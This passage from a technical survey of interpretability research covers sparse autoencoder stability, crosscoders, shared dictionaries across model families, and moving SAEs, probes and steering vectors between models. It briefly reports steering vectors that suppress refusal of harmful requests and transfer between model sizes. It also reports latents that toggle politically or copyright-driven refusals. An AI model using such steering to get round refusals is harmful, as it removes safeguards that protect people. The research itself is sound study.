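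Two SAEs can disagree without either being wrong. In a synthetic test in *Position*, SAEs with 160 latents learned 80 true features. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.95 between each SAE and the true features, but only 0.77 between the SAEs themselves. When an SAE has more latents than there are features, several latents can be good versions of the same feature, and different runs keep different versions.

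A latent that always comes back also need not be a basic feature. If a single "blue square" latent makes the representation sparser, SAEs may learn it from every seed. The two views are therefore largely compatible. At a given dictionary size, the data and the training objective determine many of the latents, but a different size can give a different stable set. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between how well SAEs agreed across seeds and how well they recovered the true directions in synthetic data. But the features in those data occurred independently, so the result provides little evidence about features that often occur together in real text.

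### Making dictionaries more consistent

The simplest remedy is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents:

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
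| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

In this comparison, the more stable the dictionary, the less variance it explained.

HierarchicalTopK is trained to reconstruct each activation well with several different numbers of active latents. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* uses a related method, which puts the latents in a fixed order and trains progressively larger groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation on their own. Swapping two latents then changes the loss, which limits how differently separate runs can arrange the dictionary.

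Pooling latents avoids most of the loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly better on automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents removes only the intended concept. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs instead of one. Tuning also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. To match features between models, researchers may not need the new SAE. They could train a few SAEs on each model and leave out the latents that rarely reappear.

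Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the decoder directions can point. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters, put the cluster centres in the rows of a matrix C, and build the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. Λ is a small correction of limited length. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, with almost the same explained variance (0.893 against 0.895). Part of the gain may come from the starting point, because the published pseudocode starts each direction at a cluster centre, and runs that use the same centres would begin with the same dictionary. The method may work less well for text, since Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive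 reconstructions with it on language model activations.

Choi and colleagues attribute the differences between training runs to the encoder. In a standard SAE, the encoder computes all the activities in one step, and these are often not the best ones for the dictionary. In one synthetic test, they kept the dictionary fixed and searched for better activities for each input, which raised the correlation with the true activities from 0.83 to 0.98. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with this search throughout training. Across two vision and two language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six other types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The correlation between the activities of matched latents was 13.3% above the best alternative.

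Choi and colleagues also found that duplicate latents can inflate consistency scores. Without a penalty for similar latents, the average cosine similarity on the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but thousands of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. ConSDL takes more compute to train than a standard SAE because it searches separately for every input, and they have tested it only on small models.

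## Can several models share one dictionary of features?

Separately trained dictionaries differ even when they are trained on the same model, which limits how well researchers can match their latents. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on several models at once. Each latent then has the same index in every model, so it needs no matching.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one shared set of latents for several models, layers or checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. If models A and B have activation vectors h_A and h_B for the same token, the crosscoder computes

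z = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z + b_A

ĥ_B = D_B z + b_B

where E stands for encoder weights and D for decoder weights. Each latent has a single activity per token, to which both models contribute, but two decoder directions, one in each space. The models can have different widths, and the two directions don't have to resemble each other. In effect, a crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs.

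Training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ z(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

where the sum runs over latents, z is a latent's activity, and d_A and d_B are its decoder directions. The last term keeps the number of active latents low. It adds the two lengths instead of treating d_A and d_B as one long vector, and this choice matters. A shared latent with activity 1 and length 1 in both models costs 2λ, and two latents that each serve one model also cost 2λ together. With one long vector, the shared latent would cost only 1.41λ, so training would favour sharing. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, latents specific to one model appear only when the lengths are added.

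To find those latents, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means that the latent helps reconstruct only Model A, a value near 0 means only Model B, and 0.5 means both equally.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents' relative norms in the two models fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared latents had similar directions in both models, as expected given that fine-tuning started from the base model's weights, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. They couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

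Crosscoders can also cover several checkpoints of one model, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

### Shared latents that look specific

The three groups are partly an artefact of the penalty, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They described two ways a feature shared by both models can end up with a latent that seems to belong only to the chat model.

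One of these is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s to a model's activations, and the latent reconstructs it with length p. The loss for that model is (s − p)² + λp, which is smallest at p = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, if the feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the latent reconstructs it with lengths 0.8 and 0. The latent's relative norm is then 1, although the true lengths would give 0.83.

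The other is latent decoupling. As calculated above, the penalty is the same for one shared latent and two model-specific ones with the same activity. A single feature can therefore split into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both problems, they took each chat-only latent and looked for the multiple β of its chat direction that best explains the base model's activations:

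β = argmin Σ ‖βz d_chat − h_base‖²

They divided this β by the chat model's β. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and on the reconstruction, decoupling. The test places a chat direction directly in the base model's space, so it works only for models with nearly the same coordinates.

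In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of tokens. This removes the pressure that pushed short decoder directions to zero. It also discourages splitting a feature into two latents, because they would use up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test.

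They also tested whether the latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, the top half reduced the divergence near the start of the response by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, latents with higher relative norms did no better than the others. Even the full BatchTopK dictionary removed only 59% of the divergence over whole responses, so it misses much of what fine-tuning changed.

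Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also point out a bias in the opposite direction. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so a dictionary with too few latents for all the features will use most of them for shared features. The few specific latents then tend to combine several features. In their comparisons of Claude models, specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They made the specific latents easier to interpret by reserving a small group of latents for shared features and giving that group a lower penalty.

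A relative norm near 0.5 can also mislead. *fmxcoders* found that in crosscoders trained across the layers of a single model, decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers drove each latent's activity on average. Similarly, a latent in a two-model crosscoder may help reconstruct both models' activations even though only one model activates it.

### One dictionary for three vision models

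Giving each model its own encoder makes it possible to check which models activate a latent. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations, and used the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of every model:

z = TopK(E_i(h_i − b_i))

loss = Σⱼ ‖h_j − D_j z‖

Here i is the chosen model and j runs over all the models. To keep the loss low, each encoder has to produce latents that the other models' decoders can use.

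A dictionary of 6,144 latents was trained on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images with text) and a ViT image classifier. The latents computed from each model's activations explained some of the variance in the activations of the other two. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models, according to an entropy score that is 1 for equal use and 0 for use by one model alone. A second group scored around 0.6. A latent used equally by exactly two models would score log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, so this group probably consists mostly of features that two models share.

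Models can use a latent equally without using it on the same images. When a latent was active in DINOv2, it was active in all three models on the same image patch only 27% of the time on average. The figures for SigLIP and ViT were 34% and 33%. For the hundred or so most important latents, these figures were 50–80%. Thasarathan and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.89 between how often the models activate a latent together and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Part of this correlation is automatic, since both quantities increase with how often the latent is active.

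A few latents were active almost only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. DINOv2's training on different crops of the same picture could explain why it represents geometry in more detail.

Between 23% and 38% of the universal latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in SAEs trained on each model separately. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds also leave many latents unmatched, so the comparison needs their match rate as a baseline.

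### Latents reserved for one model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared language models from different families, mainly to find differences. Before training, they divided the crosscoder's latents into three groups: one for Model A, one for Model B and one for both. A latent in the first group can read from and write to Model A only, so training can't turn it into a shared latent. In synthetic data with known features, this design recovered more of the model-specific features than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too.

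The relative norm of a reserved latent is 0 or 1 by design, so it can't show whether the feature is actually specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and they subtracted the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score.

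In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a crosscoder reserved 5% of its latents for features specific to one model. More of these reserved latents had the maximum score of 5 than the latents with the most extreme relative norms in a standard crosscoder. Scores for shared latents had almost the same distribution in both crosscoders. A score of 5 doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature, because a linear map fitted to overall activations may translate a rare direction badly.

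One Qwen latent represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen answer questions about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen give more truthful answers instead of refusing. Steering a Llama latent for American exceptionalism shifted Llama's answers in a similar way. Across 30 prompts for each latent, steering had a strong effect in the latent's own model and almost none in the other.

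Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a latent that controls whether GPT-OSS refuses requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had not expected this feature, so it is better evidence for the method than the political features, which earlier work had suggested.

These examples are atypical because most reserved latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also depended on the seed. All three runs with 5% reserved latents found the Communist Party feature, but only two found the one for American exceptionalism. A latent that is specific to one model doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama can discuss the Communist Party's positions, but it seems to have no direction with the same effect on its answers.

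### How SharedSAE works

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) wanted a dictionary that researchers could label once and then use with each model separately. Their *SharedSAE* covers Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from different families and use different tokenizers. It has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

Because the four tokenizers split text differently, the method aligns the text before training. It lengthens whichever model's window covers the least text until all four windows contain the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token of its window. This algorithm extends one that Jiralerspong and Bricken used for two models. For 93% of windows, one token from each model is enough.

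Each model m has its own encoder, which turns its activation h_m into a list of latent activities:

a_m = ReLU(E_m(h_m − b_m) + c_m)

The four models then vote on which latents to keep. Each list is divided by its length, and the 128 latents with the highest totals win:

I = TopK(Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖)

Here is an example with two models, three latents and room for only one winner:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
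|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Plain total | 3 | 304 | 400 |
| Total after dividing by length | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The plain total selects latent 3, which Model A doesn't use at all, whereas the normalised vote selects latent 2, which is active in both models. Normalisation is necessary for real activations because their typical lengths differ by a factor of about a thousand between the models. In a trial without it, Gemma supplied 93% of the vote.

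After the vote, each model keeps its own activities for the selected latents and discards the rest. Its decoder reconstructs its activation from these, and the other models' decoders try to reconstruct *their* activations from them too, after rescaling. The loss combines both kinds of error:

loss = mean error on own activations + mean error on other models' activations

plus a small term that revives latents that are never active. Each error is the squared distance divided by the squared length of the true activation.

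In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Explained variance for Gemma alone was only 0.155 in an earlier version without these steps, compared with 0.727 when they made up half of the training steps.

### Results on four models

| Dictionary | Explained variance, own activations | Explained variance, other models' activations |
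|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE, one model selects | 0.803 | – |
| SharedSAE, all models vote | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE, same data | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| Crosscoder, same data | 0.574 | – |

Sharing a dictionary reduces the explained variance by about 3%. Ognev and colleagues also tested how well the models predict the next token when their activations are replaced with the SAE reconstructions. Compared with replacing the activations with their average, the shared dictionary's reconstructions recovered 95.7% of the lost performance, and those from separate SAEs recovered 96.3%. SharedSAE has as many parameters as four separate SAEs, since each model still needs its own encoder and decoder. It saves work because researchers label one set of latents instead of four.

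When each model selected its latents independently, the activity of SharedSAE's latents had a median correlation of 0.785 between models. For separately trained SAEs, the median correlation between each latent and its best match in another model was 0.428. The shared latents correlate across model families about as well as matched latents from two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds, which had a median correlation of 0.770.

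### How much agreement comes from the training

Unlike the training of matched SAEs, SharedSAE's training rewards agreement. Some of SharedSAE's scores would therefore be high even if the models had little in common.

A joint vote makes all four models use the same latents, which raises the correlation between their activities. In SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, the median correlation was 0.94 under a joint vote and zero when each model selected latents alone. SharedSAE's median fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.785. SPARC's zero comes from latents that are rarely active, and its correlations remained around 0.75 on a core of about 7,600 latents that Gemma also uses.

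The loss includes a term for cross-model reconstruction. When Ognev and colleagues removed it in an earlier version, explained variance across models fell from 0.602 to 0.042, while reconstruction of a model's own activations hardly changed. The figure of 0.749 was measured on new text, so it doesn't simply reflect memorisation. But the test uses some information from the target model, which helps select the latents and supplies the length of its encoder's output for rescaling. In a stricter test, the source model alone selected the latents, and the scale was fixed for each pair of models. The translated activations still recovered 94% of the target's lost next-token performance, against 95–97% for the target's own latents. This is strong evidence that the latents carry information across models.

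Models that select latents separately aren't guaranteed to choose the same ones, although the single-model training steps encourage it. On average, 59 of the 128 latents each model chose were common to all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Using only these shared latents gave an explained variance of 0.725. On Wikipedia articles, which weren't in the dictionary's training data, the median correlation was 0.72.

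The loss doesn't compare the geometry of the decoders, but their directions were still arranged more similarly than chance would predict, with an SVCCA score of 0.34 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. The loss doesn't use the latents' meanings either. Ognev and colleagues tested 100 latents and kept the descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one model. These descriptions still averaged 0.85 across all four models. But only about 17% passed the filter, and descriptions naturally transfer if the models activate a latent on the same text.

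Causal effects are a more independent test, and they showed weaker agreement. The researchers strengthened a latent in each of two models and compared the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. Differences in language and word fragments lower this number. For example, Gemma may promote "sedimentary" while Qwen promotes the Chinese equivalent. Still, a shared description is not enough to predict what a latent does in each model.

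### Attaching a new model

Ognev and colleagues add a model by freezing the dictionary, including the original models' encoders and decoders, and training only the new model's encoder and decoder. The original models select the latents in half of the training steps, and the new model selects them in the other half. The researchers tested this method by leaving out each of the four models in turn and attaching it to a dictionary trained on the other three. The attached models averaged 97.9% of the explained variance of a separate SAE, and their latents correlated with those of the original models as strongly as if all four had been trained together.

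Three more models fitted the four-model dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers, reached 97% of its separate SAE's score. Hunyuan-1.8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B slightly exceeded theirs. A simpler method, which linearly maps a new model's activations into Qwen3's space and uses Qwen3's encoder, reached only 67–69% in the two cases tested.

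The descriptions were written before these models joined, so they couldn't have been tailored to the new models. For six latents found by a targeted search, including ones for positive appraisal and for hedging, the newly attached models responded to much the same passages as the original four, with activity correlations of 0.64 to 0.99. This agreement is partly a result of training, because the new encoders learned from latents that the original models had selected. However, training couldn't guarantee that a new model would reconstruct its activations so well from these latents when it selects them on its own. Attaching an untrained network in the same way would be a useful control.

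### One adapter pair per model

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects language models through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions instead of a shared dictionary. Each model has two linear maps, one into the space and one out of it. The method first rescales each model's activations to have similar variance in all directions, and two small networks shared by all models process them on the way in and out. Training rewards reconstruction within and between models, and also requires each text's vectors from different models to be closer to each other than to the vectors of other texts.

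A dense space like this can work with more than one kind of tool. Kim and colleagues trained one SAE on the shared vectors of four models, then attached a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its two linear maps. For any two of the five models, the sets of 32 active latents had a Jaccard overlap (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 0.6, so about 24 of the 32 were the same. Pairs that included OLMo overlapped as much as the others. But training had already brought the vectors close together, and an SAE that receives nearly the same vector twice will select nearly the same latents. The overlap therefore measures the alignment more than it provides separate evidence of shared features.

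The probes are better evidence because the space was trained without labels. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes for nine properties, such as toxicity and refusal, on the four original models, then applied the probes unchanged to OLMo. The average AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, was 0.959 for OLMo and 0.966 for the original models.

These results apply only to models that passed a screening test. A linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B had to pick out the right text from 4,096 more than half the time. The accepted models scored at least 90%, and the rejected ones at most 5%. The shared space also has a fixed size of 3,072 dimensions, which limits wider models. A linear map from it can reach only 75% of OLMo's 4,096 dimensions. OLMo's variance is spread almost evenly across its dimensions, so the map can explain only about 75% of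 it, close to the 0.73 that Kim and colleagues measured after attaching OLMo.

They also passed one model's translated activations to another model's upper layers. The combined model predicted the same next token as the second model 72–88% of the time, 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two original models' predictions matched. A combination of Llama's lower layers and Qwen's upper layers identified itself as Qwen.

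## Do features still work after they are moved to another model?

Two latents can be active on the same texts and still have different effects on their models. A stricter test is to move a probe, a steering vector or a whole SAE from one model to another and check whether it still works. If it does, researchers can do expensive work once on a small model and reuse the results on larger ones.

### Moving a whole SAE

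Chen and colleagues moved SAEs with the pairs of affine maps they had fitted between a smaller Model A and a larger Model B. Write the maps as

T↓(h) = P↓h + c↓

T↑(h) = P↑h + c↑

where T↓ leads from B to A and T↑ leads back. To use A's SAE on a vector h from Model B, map h down to A, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Putting the first map into the encoder gives

z = σ(W_enc(P↓h + c↓) + b_enc) = σ((W_enc P↓)h + (W_enc c↓ + b_enc))

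and applying the second map to the decoder's output gives

ĥ = P↑(W_dec z + b_dec) + c↑ = (P↑W_dec)z + (P↑b_dec + c↑)

Both lines have the form of an ordinary SAE, so the three steps can be combined into a single SAE that runs directly on Model B. Its encoder is W_enc P↓, its decoder is P↑W_dec, and it has two new biases. The encoder uses the map from B to A and the decoder uses the map from A to B, as the earlier rule for reading and writing directions requires.

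The next table shows how well the SAEs worked before and after the move, with no further training. The loss columns give the increase in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations.

| Models | Explained variance, smaller model | Explained variance, larger model | Added loss, smaller model | Added loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
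| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but much worse than they did in their original models. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the transferred SAEs can't detect or write anything in the dimensions of the larger model that the maps don't reach.

A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues found that on Pythia-160m, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than an SAE with random starting weights. This figure includes fitting the maps, which took only 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full SAE training run. But it leaves out training the SAE for the smaller model, which took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, about two-thirds of a full run on the larger one. The method therefore saves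 compute only for researchers who want both SAEs anyway.

During this training, the decoder directions changed less than those of SAEs that started from random weights. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the transferred directions were already close to their final ones. It could also mean that SAEs tend to stay near where they start, which would fit the finding that different seeds give different dictionaries.

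### Which features survive the move

Chen and colleagues compared individual latents before and after the move by scoring each latent on every token. The score is the latent's activity multiplied by how much its decoder direction favours the token that actually comes next. They then correlated the original latent's scores in Model A with the transferred latent's scores in Model B. This measures activity and partly accounts for effect, but it ignores what later layers do with the direction.

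Chen and colleagues also sorted the latents into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote each sentence several times, keeping its structure but changing its content, so that a list of fruit might become a list of animals. They called a latent structural if it was active in every version, as a latent for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise.

Between the two GPT-2 models, structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents varied more, with many among the best transfers and many among the worst. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while the basic structure of language stays similar. But the "semantic" category would also include latents that respond erratically to structure, which would also not activate in every version. Such latents may account for some of the bad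 transfers.

A few latents have a known role inside the model. One in GPT-2 small makes a later attention head (a unit that copies information between tokens) attend to the first token of the text, which effectively switches the head off. When moved to GPT-2 medium, the latent had the same effect on a head there. It also had the opposite effect in that model, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

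### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Transfer should be easiest between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because their axes should still agree and researchers can try the SAE without any map. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested this on two pairs of models:

| | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on maths | Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on Python |
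|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Explained variance, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Explained variance, fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Added loss, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Added loss, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |

The Mistral SAE worked almost as well as before. The Gemma SAE failed completely, with a squared error more than eleven times that of always guessing the average activation. These figures exclude unusually long activation vectors, which are fewer than 1% of the total, because they make the scores unstable.

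The Gemma model differed more from its base. Its developer had fine-tuned it from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, so it had gone through two rounds of further training. Earlier work had found that Gemma 2B's SAEs don't transfer to the instruction-tuned version, and had traced this to an unusually large change in the weights. The similarity of the activations would have predicted both outcomes, so comparing activations is an easy first check, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

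Even in Gemma, about 10% of the sampled latents kept an activity correlation above 0.8 with their counterparts in the base model. The directions of the rest could have moved together, in which case a fitted map might recover them, as a rotation did between two checkpoints of Pythia. Nobody tried this on the Gemma pair. The tests also used the SAEs' original training text, so they don't show how well the SAEs work on maths or code, where we expect fine-tuning to have changed the models most.

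### Steering a large model with a small one

A steering vector is easier to move than an SAE because it is a single direction. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that an affine map connects any two models with the same tokenizer and training data, and tested this by steering Gemma 2 9B with vectors from Gemma 2 2B. They fitted the map on general text, mixed with chats for the instruction-tuned models. Each steering vector was the difference between the average activations on prompts with a behaviour and prompts without it.

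In one test, the vector was meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated the responses as harmful or harmless, and the vector transferred from the smaller model to the larger had about the same effect as the larger model's own. Transfer in the other direction also worked. Each plotted point averages only 15 responses, so the test could miss a moderate difference.

A second test measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other on multiple-choice questions. On most tasks, its preferences when steered with the transferred vector correlated highly with its preferences when steered with the larger model's own vector. However, the unsteered model's preferences already vary from question to question, so two vectors that had no effect would give a correlation of 1. Correlating the *changes* in preference relative to the unsteered model would be a better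 test.

Bello and colleagues also give a formula for the transferred vector that includes the map's constant term. The constant should cancel, since a steering vector is a difference between two averages:

(Ax₁ + p) − (Ax₂ + p) = A(x₁ − x₂)

Leaving p in adds the same extra push whatever the behaviour. Chen and colleagues leave it out.

As further evidence, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the SAE decoder directions of the 9B model to those of the 2B model, pairing latents by index. The error was about 114, which is what we would expect from unrelated dictionaries if each direction has length 1, as is usual for SAEs. The 16,384 directions then have a total squared length of 16,384. The larger model has 3,584 dimensions, so a linear map can fit 3,584/16,384 of this by chance, which leaves 12,800, or an error of about 113. Random matrices gave much larger errors, but probably only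 because their entries were larger. The steering results don't depend on this comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested steering between the same two sizes of Gemma 2, using vectors that switch the response from English to another language. The table gives the share of responses in the target language for some of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
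|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Greek | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Hungarian | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Languages that are more common in web text transferred better. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text that is mostly English. If Hungarian hardly ever occurs in that text, the fit has little data on where to map the Hungarian direction. The French result is more surprising, because the borrowed vector worked far better than the 9B model's own. Since the 9B model can be steered into French, its own vector's low score reflects a bad vector or a bad choice of strength rather than a missing feature.

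Vectors for instructions about format transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they took these vectors from the end of a chat prompt, where there are special formatting tokens that the map was not trained on.

### The data behind the map

A map fitted on the same prompts that produced the steering vector can make transfer succeed trivially. With fewer prompts than dimensions in Model A, least squares can usually fit Model B's activations exactly, even for unrelated models. The map then sends A's average for each set of prompts to B's average, so it also sends the difference between A's averages to the difference between B's. The "transferred" vector is therefore B's own steering vector, and it will work whether or not the models share features. A map fitted on unrelated text can't reproduce B's vector this way, because the fit uses no information about which prompts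 show the behaviour.

Bello and colleagues describe this as one of the main differences between their study and one from the same year by Oozeer and colleagues, who fitted their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a non-linear autoencoder as the map, and their results for affine maps were mixed or negative. Fitting on the same data should have made affine transfer easier, so it can't by itself explain why their affine maps did worse. The choice of models, layers or training settings may matter more.

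### Probes and steering vectors

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used the stricter design on three models from different families: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved probes and steering vectors for two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. Strong steering can change a model's answers just by disrupting the model, so they compared steering vectors at strengths that changed its predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

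The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own steering vectors. They did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Part of this gap arises because the models' own probes were nearly perfect, which pushes the ratios for probes towards 1. On a scale without this ceiling, transferred probes kept 65–79%, still more than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment worse than the neutral ones (R² of 0.13–0.47 versus 0.48–0.70), so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

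They also found that the best probe and the best steering vector differ within a single model. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ the covariance of the activations within each group. They tested the directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

up to length, where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When λ is small, w avoids directions in which texts vary a lot for other reasons, which helps a probe separate the two groups. On truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as Δμ. We therefore can't speak of moving "the truth direction" without saying whether it is for reading or for steering.

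Other results for transfer between families are harder to interpret. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises work by Agarwal, who moved concept vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The transferred vectors had a success rate of 71.0%, which was not significantly different from the 68.0% for the models' own vectors. This rate counts whether an effect occurred at the best strength for each pair, so it gives little information about the size of the effect.

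### The vector that most raises a word

All these steering vectors come from averages of activations, which show where a model places texts but not what a push will do. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, started from the model's output instead. At the last layer, the score of a word t is, up to scaling, the dot product of the final vector with the word's output embedding uₜ. A small push δ at an earlier layer changes the final vector by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each final coordinate changes with each earlier one. The score therefore changes by

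uₜ·(Jδ) = (Jᵀuₜ)·δ

For a push δ of a given length, this is largest when δ points along vₜ = Jᵀuₜ. For example, suppose the later layers turn (a, b) into (a + 3b, b) and the word's score is the first coordinate of the result. Then vₜ is (1, 3), because a push along the second coordinate raises the score three times as much as an equal push along the first. In a real model, J depends on the text, so Murphy and Brostow averaged it over many passages. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this method in 2026 as the Jacobian lens.

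They computed these vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. Across the 207 pairs of models from different families, the average CKA rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 in late layers. They used a version of CKA that corrects for chance, and shuffling the words gave a CKA of 0.002, so the widths of the models can't explain the agreement.

The output embeddings might explain this agreement, since every vₜ is computed from one. These embeddings alone have a CKA of 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow kept them but replaced the weights of the transformer blocks with random numbers, late-layer CKA was 0.57. Most of the original late-layer CKA of 0.78 therefore doesn't require trained blocks. The trained blocks also contribute, because the agreement left after removing the part that the output embeddings predict still rose from 0.40 in early layers to 0.54 in late ones.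 Removing statistics about which words occur together lowered late-layer CKA only from 0.78 to 0.72.

### What the 92% measures

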